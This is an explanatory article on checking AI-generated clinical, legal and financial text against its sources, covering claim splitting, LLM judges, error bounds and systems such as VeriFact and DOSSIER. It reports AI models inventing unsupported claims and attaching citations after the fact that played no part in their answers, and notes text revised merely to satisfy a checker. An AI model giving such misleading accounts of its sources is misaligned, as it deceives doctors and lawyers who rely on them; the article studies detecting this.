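# Verifying and explaining the factual consistency of AI-generated medical, legal and financial text

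## Factual consistency and the parts of a check

Factual consistency is agreement between a generated text and its source, the record a reader could check the text against. In medicine the source may be a patient's chart or the transcript of a consultation, in law a court opinion, and in finance the annual report a company files with its regulator. Language models now draft discharge summaries, court briefs and answers about company accounts, which people then have to sign or act on. *AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models handle false premises, lists healthcare, finance and law among the high-risk domains in the sense of the EU's AI Act, where AI can significantly affect health, safety and fundamental rights.

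A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly assigning probabilities to possible next words and choosing a likely one. This procedure does not look up facts. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, concludes that such a system gives the answer it calculates to be most likely, with no assurance that the answer is right, so occasional errors are to be expected. Researchers call a fluent but unsupported statement a hallucination.

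The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search program fetches passages from a collection of documents and adds them to the model's input before the model writes its answer. The model often marks each sentence with the passage it supposedly came from. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call this marker "a promise about provenance". RAG gives the reader passages to look up, but the model can still misread a passage, merge two of them, or fill a gap with information from its training. A person or program therefore has to compare the text with its source. A program that does this is called a checker, and a checker that consists of a language model with a written instruction is called an LLM judge.

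### Consistency and truth

*TRUE* (2022), a comparison of automatic checkers, defines a text as factually consistent if all its factual information is consistent with the text it is based on, whether or not that information is true in the real world. It uses this definition because what counts as true in the world depends on the knowledge and beliefs of whoever is judging, while comparison with a fixed document is a much better-defined task.

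Suppose a clerk types "no known drug allergies" into the chart of a patient who once had a severe reaction to penicillin. A discharge summary that repeats the entry is consistent with the chart but false. Now suppose the chart has no allergy entry, and the model writes "allergic to penicillin" and happens to be right. That summary is inconsistent with the chart even though it is true. A checker that has only the chart should pass the first summary and flag the second. Practitioners of automated fact-checking likewise assume that the evidence documents are factual, so those documents have to be trustworthy, as *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) points out.

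Researchers use the terms for this somewhat inconsistently. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, use "faithfulness" for agreement with the source and "factuality" for agreement with the world. They also separate intrinsic hallucinations, which garble material from the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material the source does not contain. In one of their examples, a model summarizing a news article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London put the election in 2016, which was correct but appeared nowhere in the article. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adopts the same distinction but warns that other researchers take the source itself as the "fact", which gives the two words the same meaning.

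Researchers disagree about whether a true but unsupported addition should count as an error. Maynez and colleagues tolerate such additions if they improve a summary and fit both the document and background knowledge. *TRUE* counts them as inconsistent. The strict rule seems easier to defend for a discharge summary, because if the summary lists an allergy that is not in the chart, a doctor cannot tell whether it came from knowledge or a guess.

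Still, every checker needs some knowledge from outside the source. If the chart records a reaction to amoxicillin and the summary lists "penicillin allergy", the inference is correct because amoxicillin is a penicillin, but that fact comes from pharmacology, not the chart. A checker looks for entailment, which means that the claim must be true whenever the source passage is. The checker's designers decide how much background knowledge it may use to establish entailment, often without writing that decision down.

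### Three small examples

A discharge summary is the letter a hospital writes when a patient goes home, and its source is the patient's record. If the record lists a severe reaction to penicillin in 2019, an erroneous summary might name penicillamine, a different drug with a similar name, say "no allergy to penicillin", or give the wrong year. Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, built a checker for such summaries with separate tests for negation, implication, timing and numbers. These tests cover many of the ways a single short sentence can be wrong.

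**A case cited in a brief.** When a brief (a written argument to a court) cites an earlier case, the source is the court's opinion in that case. The most notorious error is citing a case that does not exist. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, consider invented references relatively easy to spot. They distinguish these from citations that misrepresent a real document or credit one document with the content of another. Examples in a brief would be a real case that held the opposite of what the brief claims, or a line from the dissenting judge presented as the ruling.

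*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) uses the example of Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025. The income statement in Apple's annual filing lists 34,550 million dollars for research and development and 27,601 million for selling, general and administrative costs, so the correct answer is 62,151 million. An answer of 57,467 million looks equally plausible but is the total for fiscal 2024. An answer of 283,111 million also includes the cost of goods sold, which makes it a different metric, and 62,151 thousand has the right digits at the wrong scale. The 2024 figure is a particular problem because it appears in the filing, so a checker that only searches for the number will find it. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "right number, wrong account" for a claim whose value passes but whose company, period, unit or accounting concept does not match.

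### The steps of a check

Most checkers follow the same steps, though their internal designs differ greatly. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) lists these steps as claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification production. General fact-checking starts by selecting the claims worth checking. Nearly every statement in a discharge summary matters to a hospital, however, so a checker for this kind of text starts by splitting it into separate statements.

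A claim is a statement small enough for a checker to judge as supported or unsupported on its own. "She reacted to penicillin in 2019 and went home on doxycycline" contains two claims. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) requires each claim to stand alone, with no unresolved "she", and to keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may". If the splitter drops the "no" from "no allergy to penicillin", the later steps check the wrong claim. The splitting model in that system receives only the answer, so that the source cannot influence how it words the claims. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) also tag each claim as either a guideline fact or a detail about the patient. Without the tag, the checker could wrongly flag a patient's blood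 pressure because a general guideline cannot confirm it.

Next the checker needs evidence. Medical records and annual reports are long, so a search step usually picks out a few passages. Masimov and colleagues retrieve the five passages whose numerical representations are closest to the claim's. If the decisive passage is not among the five, a sound claim can look unsupported. *Retromorphic Testing* guards against this by scanning overlapping chunks of the source and then judging each claim again against the whole source, since some claims need facts from more than one place.

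The next part of a check is the verdict, which is commonly "supported", "refuted", or some version of "not enough information". The wording of an LLM judge's instruction affects its verdict. *Averaging Bias* (2026) prints one such instruction in full, which says that a sentence is faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and that the judge must label the sentence not faithful when in doubt. In *FinVerify* and *VeriFin*, a language model only proposes which figures, periods and formula a financial claim involves, and fixed rules make the decisions. For example, a rule in *FinVerify* rejects any quotation the model offers as evidence if the quotation is not in the filing.

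After the check, a system may accept the text, flag it for a person, try to repair it, or abstain. *Retromorphic Testing* flags the entire answer if a single claim is unfaithful. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) repairs claims whose estimated probability of support is below 0.50. One variant deletes these claims, and another first tries to replace them with the closest fragment of the source. Masimov and colleagues rewrite only refuted claims, and store the verdict, cited passage and rationale for each claim so that a reviewer can trace every change. Deletion can remove information that readers need. If a summary garbles a patient's allergy and the repair step deletes the sentence, the false statement is gone, but the summary no longer warns about the allergy.

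Abstention means that a checker gives no verdict because it lacks support for one. Guan and colleagues distinguish it from rejection. Their system rejects a claim when it has proved a violation and abstains when it could not establish the proof it needed. If a brief cites an opinion missing from the checker's database, the case may be invented or the database may be incomplete, and a checker that cannot determine which should abstain. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes abstention as a trade-off between coverage, the share of cases a system decides, and risk, the error rate among those it decides.

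### False accepts, false alarms and omissions

Hall and colleagues call accepting an incorrect numerical claim a "false accept", and the term works equally well outside finance for any wrong claim that a checker passes. A false alarm is a sound claim or text that the checker flags. An omission is a fact that the source establishes and the text should contain but does not.

| Text | False accept | False alarm | Omission |
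|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | The checker passes "no drug allergies" although the record lists penicillin | The checker flags "penicillin allergy" because the record has "amoxicillin" | The summary never mentions the allergy |
| Brief | The checker passes a case cited for a rule that the court rejected | The checker flags an accurate paraphrase that shares few words with the opinion | The brief leaves out an exception the court attached to its rule |
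| Operating expenses | The checker passes 57,467 million for fiscal 2025 | The checker flags "62.2 billion", a correct rounding | The answer gives the total without the breakdown the question asked for |

Designers can trade false accepts against false alarms. The "when in doubt" line in the instruction from *Averaging Bias* does this by turning uncertain passes into flags. For allergies that is probably the right direction, unless doctors see so many flags that they stop reading them.

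Changing that setting does not help detect omissions, because a claim-by-claim check only examines statements that are in the text. *TRUE* notes in passing that a text covering only a subset of its source can still be consistent with it. To catch the missing allergy, a checker has to work from the record to the summary, and it needs some standard for what a summary should contain.

### Three kinds of assurance

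A hospital or law firm will want to know how far to trust a checker before relying on it. The most common evidence is accuracy on a test set, which is how often the checker agrees with people's labels for a collection of claims. A score of 95 out of 100 on those claims doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on others. Tan's (2026) framework for using AI in safety-critical work, *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, treats such testing as support for a checker's soundness, not proof of it.

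A statistical bound goes further, to cases nobody has labelled, in exchange for assumptions about how the cases arise. The simplest version takes one line of algebra. Fix the checker's acceptance rule in advance, draw accepted claims independently from the kind of text it will face, and let $\eta$ be the true share of them that are wrong. Then $k$ accepted claims all turn out sound with probability $(1-\eta)^k$. If all $k$ are in fact sound, one can state with confidence $1-\delta$ that

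$$\eta \le 1-\delta^{1/k} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{k}.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that at most 1 accepted claim in 100 is wrong requires 299 accepted claims with no errors; for 1 in 1,000, it requires 2,995. The bound describes the whole population of claims and doesn't show whether a particular claim is wrong. Tan adds that the bound does not apply to another population or another version of the model that writes the text. Conformal filtering, which removes claims that score below a threshold set on labelled examples, also gives a statistical bound.

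A logical proof does concern the displayed claim. If research and administration cost 34,550 and 27,601 million in 2025, and total operating expenses are their sum, the total cannot be 57,467 million. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of formal constraints can all hold together, can check this mechanically. But if the 2024 figures of 31,370 and 26,097 million are entered under the label "2025", the solver will prove that the total is 57,467 million without any error in logic. Tan therefore distinguishes whether the checker is sound relative to the formalisation, meaning the translation of ordinary language into constraints, from whether the formalisation captures what people meant.

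*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, ranks these from weak to strong on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, a sound bound on the probability of failure at level 9, and a proof short enough for people to check at level 10. All the levels are relative to a model of the world, which may be wrong. Tan rejects a single scale, arguing that a proof about one case and a statistical statement about a population are different kinds of thing, and that a proof of something narrow is not stronger than a bound on something broad.

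Tan's position is stronger for generated text. A proof that Apple's expenses add up does not verify the next sentence, which explains why they rose, whereas a statistical bound could cover both. Tan also asks for a minimum coverage alongside any bound on errors, because a checker could otherwise avoid false accepts by accepting nothing. A human signature records who took responsibility, but Tan's framework does not assign it a probability of correctness.

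### Two meanings of explanation

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, defines an explanation as evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. This definition covers two rather different things: evidence for a reader, such as the line in the chart that lists penicillin, and an account of what happened inside the model when it wrote the sentence.

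Wallat and colleagues show how the two come apart with a question about the capital of Germany. The model has two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and one praising Berlin's night-life. It may read the first document, answer "Berlin" and cite it. It may equally know the answer from training, write it down, and afterwards attach the first document because it fits. The output is identical, and so is its value as evidence, but in the second case the citation is no record of how the answer came about. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. For a citation to be faithful in their sense, the document must both support the statement and have had a causal effect on it. (This is a different "faithfulness" from the one in Maynez and colleagues.)

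*ContextCite* (2024) uses the terms corroborative attribution, for sources that support a statement, and contributive attribution, for sources that caused the model to write it. Corroborative evidence does not depend on the model. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) observes that the same evidence would still apply if another model produced the same sentence. Contributive attribution is useful when support is missing. If a model has misread a passage, a search for support may find nothing, while a contributive method can point to that passage.

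A doctor who signs a discharge summary mostly needs the corroborative kind of explanation, because whether the chart lists a penicillin allergy does not depend on what happened inside the model. Showing the evidence is meant to support appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An account of the model's inner process matters more to developers looking for the cause of an error. It can also help assess a claim when no source is available. For example, a probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether a claim is false. An account of the process can itself be wrong, even when the verdict is right. Phillips and colleagues therefore distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. A checker may be correct about the allergy but give a false explanation of how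 it reached that verdict.

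## Checking clinical text claim by claim against the patient's record

Scoring a long generated text by its separate claims goes back largely to FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. They had language models write biographies, split each biography into claims, and checked every claim against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that the source supports:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{\text{number of claims}}.$$

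*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach "decompose-then-verify" and describes it as popular. For clinical text, the patient's record replaces Wikipedia as the reference. This makes verification harder because every patient has a different record, much of it is shorthand, and some of it is wrong.

### Splitting text into claims

A discharge summary might contain the sentence "No further bleeding since 12 March, when the team cut her warfarin from 5 mg to 2.5 mg a day." Warfarin thins the blood, so whoever treats her next needs to know the correct dose. The sentence contains a negation, a date and two doses, and a language model could split it into claims well or badly.

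| Careful split | Careless split |
|---|---|
| The patient bled on or before 12 March | The patient has had no bleeding |
| The patient has not bled since 12 March | The patient takes 5 mg of warfarin a day |
| The team reduced the patient's warfarin on 12 March | The team changed the patient's treatment on 12 March |
| The dose before the reduction was 5 mg a day | |
| The dose after the reduction was 2.5 mg a day | |

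Suppose the original sentence is correct. The careless claim about bleeding leaves out the date, so a checker that finds a note about a bleed on 10 March will flag a sound sentence. The careless claim about warfarin is out of date, but a note from 11 March supports it, so the checker may well pass a claim that isn't in the summary. The careless claims also leave out the new dose, so nobody checks it.

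Two reasonable splits of the same sentence can also give different scores for the same error. If the record has 3 mg where the summary has 2.5 mg, the careful split scores four out of five, or 80%. A splitter that keeps the whole dose change as one claim produces three claims and a score of 67%. A checker that scores the sentence as a single unit gives it 0%. A percentage of supported claims therefore means little unless the reader knows which splitter was used.

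*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of a bad split. A generated summary listed a chest X-ray, an ECG, CT scans and an ultrasound of the heart, followed by three conditions for which the tests had found no evidence, including orbital cellulitis, an infection around the eye. The splitting model paired tests with conditions and produced the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no orbital cellulitis. No record could support that claim, because a heart ultrasound can't examine the eye.

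Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024), in *FactEHR*, measured how much models differ at this step. They collected 2,168 clinical notes of four types (procedure notes, nursing notes, progress notes and discharge summaries) from three hospital systems, and had GPT-4o, o1-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B split them. They then graded each split in both directions. Write $d$ for the note, $S$ for its sentences and $C$ for the claims a model extracted, and let $[x \models y]$ equal 1 if $x$ entails $y$ and 0 otherwise. Then

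$$\text{fact precision}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}[d\models c],\qquad \text{fact recall}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}[C\models s].$$

A splitter lowers precision when it invents or distorts claims, and lowers recall when it loses content. The careless split above scores poorly on both. Weighted recall weights each sentence by its estimated number of facts and ignores fragments such as a stray unit.

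This procedure produced 987,266 pairs of texts to test for entailment. GPT-4o labelled all of them and clinical experts labelled 1,036, so most of the labels reflect only one model's judgment. Some models produced 2.6 times as many claims per sentence as others, but a higher count did not mean better coverage. Smaller open models often left out important details, made things up or repeated themselves, and Llama 3 8B produced fewer and less consistent claims. Gemini 1.5 Flash was consistently accurate. However, in one radiology report that Munnangi and colleagues use as an example, all four models missed the radiologist's comparison with an earlier image. Newer models have replaced all four, but a hospital can run the same two-way test on whatever splitter it uses now.

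### How VeriFact works

Chung and colleagues at Stanford developed VeriFact, which applies this approach to a patient's own notes. In their January 2025 preprint, a single language model, Llama 3.1 70B, did both the splitting and the judging. The system splits the text under test into sentences or into single-fact claims, each with one subject, one relation and one object. It does the same to all the patient's earlier notes and stores the pieces in a database.

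For each claim, VeriFact searches the database by similarity of meaning and by shared words. A separate model then processes the claim together with each candidate passage and ranks the candidates. In the best configurations, the LLM judge received 50 passages from the patient's entire record, not just the current admission. Each passage came with its note type, author type and time of writing.

The judge chooses one of three labels and writes a reason. "Supported" means that the record fully backs the claim. "Not Supported" covers contradictions and claims that the record backs only in part. "Not Addressed" means that the record doesn't mention the claim. Chung and colleagues separated "Not Supported" from "Not Addressed" because a doctor would respond to them differently. A claim the record never mentions could be a hallucination or new information that the doctor wants to add.

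The worked example is a generated summary about a 77-year-old man with acute cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts. VeriFact split it into 30 claims and labelled 27 Supported, two Not Supported and one Not Addressed. According to the summary, the man had a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but according to nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure. VeriFact flagged the claim. This is a good catch because the man did have both septic shock and a breathing tube, and only the link between them was wrong.

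The other Not Supported claim was a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. VeriFact's stated reason was that the retrieved passages didn't mention it, but by its own definitions the claim should have been Not Addressed. Chung and colleagues found that the judge generally assigned Not Supported too often and Not Addressed too rarely compared with clinicians. A hospital that needs only one warning label can merge the two, which improves agreement with clinicians.

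### The clinicians' labels

To test VeriFact, Chung and colleagues built a dataset called VeriFact-BHC, named for the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that narrates the stay. They drew 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital, covering 2001 to 2012. Each patient has two narratives, one that a clinician wrote at the time and one that Llama 3.1 70B wrote from the notes. The dataset had 13,290 sentences and single-fact claims in the preprint and has 13,070 in the release that matches the published paper (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*).

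Three clinicians from a pool of 25 labelled every statement against the patient's notes, and the majority label became the ground truth. If all three chose different labels, two more clinicians labelled the statement. If those two disagreed, a third joined them to settle the label by discussion. According to the preprint, 478 statements went to this second round. The labelling took 1,618 hours, or just under two and a half minutes per judgment, including any time spent searching the chart.

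The preprint's abstract compares VeriFact's best agreement with this ground truth, 92.7%, with the highest agreement between clinicians, 88.5%. The final paper appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025, and HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives its figures as 93.2% and 88.5%. By then the group had tested nine judge models from the Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. HLTH's article doesn't give the type of statement behind either number, and in the preprint the type makes a large difference:

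| Generated summaries (preprint) | Clinicians with each other | VeriFact with the ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Single-fact claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

The 88.5% is the clinicians' general level of agreement on single-fact claims from generated text, the type of statement they found easiest, rather than the score of the best pair of clinicians. In the abstract, it appears beside VeriFact's result on sentences. When both are compared on the same type of statement, VeriFact is level with the clinicians on single-fact claims and eight points ahead on sentences.

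Even that comparison flatters VeriFact. Two clinicians who disagree may each be wrong some of the time, whereas VeriFact's opponent is a majority vote with much of the individual error averaged out. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each clinician independently picks the correct one of two labels with probability $p$. Two clinicians then agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

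Setting this to 0.885 gives $p\approx 0.94$, and 0.847 gives $p\approx 0.92$. A third label barely changes either number. On these assumptions, a typical clinician would match the correct label for about 94% of single-fact claims, clearly better than VeriFact's 88.8%, and for about 92% of sentences, about the same as VeriFact. It seems fair to call VeriFact roughly as good as one clinician on sentences, but not to call it better than clinicians.

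Agreement is also much lower on statements that may be unsupported. Where at least one of the three clinicians chose Not Supported, agreement was only 31% to 34%, depending on the type of text. When two clinicians outvote a third, one pair out of three agrees, which is 33%, so these figures suggest that clinicians were rarely unanimous that a statement lacked support. The ground truth is therefore least certain for the claims that a checker is meant to find. The average mostly reflects sound claims. In the cholangitis summary, for example, a checker that passed all 30 claims would have agreed with VeriFact on 27.

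The majority label can also be wrong, because the three clinicians can make the same mistake. They read the same chart under the same time pressure, and all three could easily miss a decisive line in an old nursing note. The calculation above, in which the majority is right about 99% of the time, assumes that their mistakes are independent. They also had only the notes in MIMIC-III, which come mainly from intensive care and leave out other wards and outpatient visits. Agreement with the majority shows that VeriFact's verdicts on this record are similar to those of clinicians, which is useful but does not show that the verdicts are correct.

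### Text written by people

VeriFact does worse on the summaries that clinicians wrote. Even with the two negative labels merged, agreement was 79.2% on single-fact claims and 78.5% on sentences. The clinicians had talked to the patient and read notes that are missing from MIMIC-III, so their summaries contain much that can't be confirmed from the available record. These summaries are also harder to split into checkable claims. 19.8% of their sentences made no checkable statement, because they were fragments, instructions or questions. Having a language model rewrite the text as single-fact claims cut that share to 0.4%.

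This also matters for generated text, because doctors edit drafts. Chung and colleagues expect VeriFact's agreement to fall from 88.8% towards 79.2% as a doctor adds information from outside the record. VeriFact may flag these additions most often, even if they are the best part of the summary.

*Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) describes a system in which a model drafts a note of a consultation and revises it, for up to three rounds, if a verifier rejects it. Across 250 consultations, the verifier accepted 98.4% of the notes by GPT-4.1 but only 32.4% of the reference notes that came with the data, although the two sets had almost the same measured factual accuracy (0.992 and 0.989). The reference notes scored much lower on completeness (82.5% against 98.5%), and they were not revised in response to the verifier. A high acceptance rate for text that a model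 has revised to satisfy a checker is therefore weak evidence that the text is better than a person's.

### Other ways to reach a verdict

A small entailment model is an older and faster alternative to an LLM judge. It is a classifier trained on pairs of texts labelled for whether the first entails the second. Given "Left pleural effusion increased from prior scan", it should accept "There is a pleural effusion on the left side." Such a model is cheap to run, fits on a hospital's own computers and returns a probability in a fraction of a second. However, Munnangi and colleagues found during early development that models such as RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, consistently did worse than GPT-4o on clinical notes. RoBERTa can also process only about 512 tokens (word fragments) at once, so it depends heavily on a search step to choose the right passage. A small model might still handle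 the obvious cases before an LLM judge checks the rest, provided someone measures how many errors it misses.

**Database queries.** Much of a patient's record is in tables of drugs, laboratory results and vital signs, which a program can search exactly. In *DOSSIER*, Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues (2024) built a checker that turns a claim into a database query. The words in the claim may not appear in the tables. For example, the claim may be that the patient was given a vasodilator (a drug that widens blood vessels) at least twice, while the medication table may list only a particular drug, such as nitroprusside.

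DOSSIER first maps the medical terms in the claim to codes from a standard vocabulary, so that "blood thinner" and "anticoagulant" get the same code. A language model then writes a query from the coded claim and the tables' column headings, without receiving any of the patient's data. The query runs on the hospital's own machine against the patient's tables and a store of 7.3 million general medical relations, such as that nitroprusside is a vasodilator. If the query returns two or more rows, DOSSIER labels the claim true and gives those rows as evidence. If it returns nothing, the label is "not enough information", since staff may have given a drug without recording it.

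With Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 model, DOSSIER's accuracy ranged from 68.9% to 84.2% depending on the difficulty of the claim. The right answer for half of the 4,250 test claims was "not enough information", so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 50%. Zhang and colleagues generated all the claims from 20 templates. When they had Claude 2 reword a sample of 500, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.8%.

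The advantage of this method is that a doctor who can't read a query can still read the rows it returns, such as three lines of a medication table. Zhang and colleagues examined 100 correct verdicts and found that the rows properly supported every one. Wrong verdicts are harder to check. For a claim about heart rates below 142, the model's query searched for rates of 142 and above, which a reader would notice by looking at the rows. For a claim about a penicillin-containing product, the tagging programs returned the code for a penicillin allergy instead. An error like that can leave the query with no relevant rows, so the reader can't spot the mistake by looking at them. DOSSIER also can't read free-text notes, which contain much of the information about a patient.

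**Fixed rules.** Zeba and colleagues' checker also converts both the generated claims and the patient's record into a structured form, with an entity, an attribute, a value and a time for each claim, and compares the two by fixed rules. The rules always give the same verdict for the same input, and a reviewer can see which element failed to match. But the comparison is only as good as the extraction of those four elements from each sentence. Two clinicians judged 97 of 104 generated summaries (93.27%) clinically consistent. This figure mainly describes the quality of the summaries, whereas VeriFact's similar 93.2% describes agreement between a checker and people.

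Clinical notes are harder to check against tables when they describe more than single values. A doctor may write that a patient "remained stable" or "improved after diuretics", while the tables hold hundreds of timed measurements. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this problem called EHR-ReasonCon. Annotators, with advice from physicians, labelled 8,042 items in 105 MIMIC-III notes, such as drugs and findings, as consistent or inconsistent with 14 tables.

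They labelled 2,195 items inconsistent, about 27% overall and 42% in discharge summaries. People wrote these notes, so the figures are a reason not to treat any part of the record as fully reliable. However, an item counts as inconsistent whenever the tables don't support it, which includes things that happened but that nobody entered in a table, so the 42% figure doesn't mean that 42% of a typical discharge summary is false.

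Kwon and colleagues also built a checker, EHR-Inspector, in which a language model searches the tables with special tools. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it correctly classified 77% of the labelled items in discharge summaries under a lenient standard that accepts clinically equivalent answers, and 69% under a strict one. An earlier system, CheckEHR, scored 49% and 45% with the same model. Within EHR-Inspector, MedGemma 27B, a model specialised for medicine, scored 49% and 43%, while the general-purpose Qwen3 32B scored 56% and 51%. Medical vocabulary appears to help less on this task than the ability to work methodically through tables.

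**Risk grades.** All these checkers count claims as if every error mattered equally, so a wrong age counts as much as a wrong warfarin dose. For *MedVAL-Bench*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2026) instead asked 12 physicians to grade the risk of a whole text. At level 1 expert review is unnecessary, at level 2 it is optional, at level 3 it is required, and at level 4 an expert must rewrite the text. In one level 4 example, the source has "No pleural effusion" but the generated impression has "Small pleural effusion".

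The benchmark covers 840 generated texts from six tasks, including drafting notes from consultations and translating hospital courses into Spanish. The physicians also recorded the type of each error, including missing claims, which a claim-by-claim check cannot detect, and overstated or understated severity, urgency or confidence. This kind of grade is closer to the decision a doctor faces about whether to read the draft closely or throw it out. But the writing models were told to include errors at randomly chosen risk levels, so the benchmark can test whether a checker recognises serious errors, but not how often models make them unprompted.

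### Missed passages

A verdict of "Not Addressed" depends on the search as much as on the record. The number of retrieved passages affected VeriFact's agreement with clinicians more than any other setting, and agreement was still rising at 50 passages, the most the hardware allowed. EHR-Inspector can keep searching indefinitely, but it often stops too soon. When Kwon and colleagues sorted 100 errors from each of four models by type, premature conclusions were the most common for every model.

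This problem especially affects statements of absence. To support "no history of stroke", a checker must establish that no note in the record mentions one. If the judge sees only fifty passages and the one note about a stroke is passage 51, it may well pass the claim. DOSSIER's rule for empty results avoids this mistake, but it also makes the system abstain on many true statements. A hospital could reduce the danger by giving the judge the allergy list and the current medication list whatever the search returns.

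### Errors copied from note to note

Clinicians often start a new note by copying the previous one, which also copies any mistakes in it. Suppose someone enters "history of COPD" (a chronic lung disease) in the wrong patient's chart, and the phrase then appears in 20 daily notes. A search for COPD will return many of these notes, which will look like overwhelming support for the claim even though all 20 repeat a single mistake. VeriFact's explanation for accepting a COPD claim about the man with cholangitis was that multiple entries supported it. Nothing suggests the entry was wrong in his case, but the explanation would sound just as convincing if it were.

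Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, and that an error can survive in old notes after a clinician has corrected it in newer ones. Retrieving more of the record doesn't help and may make the problem worse. Comparing notes with tables helps somewhat. For example, a patient with long-standing COPD would usually have inhalers on the medication list, so their absence casts doubt on the diagnosis. Generated summaries can also add errors to the record, because once a doctor signs one, the next checker will use it as evidence.

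### The order of events

Checking the warfarin sentence requires knowing which dose came first. VeriFact gives its judge the time of each note, and Chung and colleagues tried three ways of presenting the passages: in order of relevance, with absolute dates, and with times relative to discharge. The relevance and absolute-date formats did equally well, so they concluded that the judge was insensitive to ordering and time markers. Perhaps most claims in a hospital-course summary don't depend on order. But the judge may also mostly ignore the dates, in which case it would accept "takes 5 mg of warfarin a day" based on an outdated note.

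EHR-Inspector converts expressions such as "postoperative day 3" into dates, labels each item as past, active or planned, and checks only the active items, since the tables cover only the current stay. Without this filter, precision in one test fell from 72% to 63%, because the system was checking old history and future plans against tables that couldn't contain them. Removing the tools that search by time window also worsened the results, while removing the tools that look up the names of table items slightly improved them. The filter leaves the patient's past history unchecked, including any forgotten allergy.

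Small details of wording can also change the verdict. In one DOSSIER error, the claim was about a drug given "since" an earlier prescription, and heparin counted as both the drug and the earlier prescription. The reference query included the moment of that prescription and returned "true", while the model's query excluded it and returned "not enough information". Zhang and colleagues attribute this to vagueness in the claim, and neither reading is clearly wrong.

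### Inference stated as fact

Suppose a patient's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, doubles in two days, and the generated summary says "developed acute kidney injury". The rise meets the usual definition, but no doctor recorded that diagnosis. VeriFact's judge might well accept the statement, since Chung and colleagues present the system's ability to evaluate statements that call for clinical interpretation as a strength. The annotators of EHR-ReasonCon would check whether the measurements meet the clinical criteria and probably label the statement consistent.

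*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) prints a stricter instruction for an LLM judge that compares claims with a clinician's own summary. The judge must not use outside medical knowledge to decide whether a claim is plausible, and must label a plausible claim "not addressed" if the clinician didn't mention it. The judge must also label a claim contradicted if its certainty differs from the clinician's, whether the text has "pneumonia" where the clinician wrote "possible pneumonia" or hedges something the clinician stated outright.

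The rule on certainty seems right for a document that other doctors will act on, because once one summary drops "possible" from a diagnosis, later summaries may never restore it. The ban on outside knowledge is more debatable. It stops the judge from passing a plausible guess, but it could also make the judge flag the kidney diagnosis, which most doctors would accept immediately. A label such as "inferred", shown next to the two creatinine values, would be more informative to the signing doctor than "supported" or "not addressed". Neither VeriFact nor the stricter instruction includes such a label.

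## Finding what a generated text leaves out

A claim-by-claim check examines only what is in the text, so a discharge summary with 30 supported claims scores 30 out of 30 even if it omits the patient's penicillin allergy. Checking the source's facts against the text is harder, because there may be hundreds of them and a good summary leaves most of them out.

### Omissions in AI scribes' notes

An AI scribe is a program that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial scribes on scripted consultations. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) ran five scribes on 14 simulated consultations between December 2024 and February 2025,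 and omissions averaged 76.3% of errors. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) gave transcripts to ChatGPT-4 rather than testing a commercial scribe. Omissions made up 86.3% of its errors, the highest figure in the three studies.

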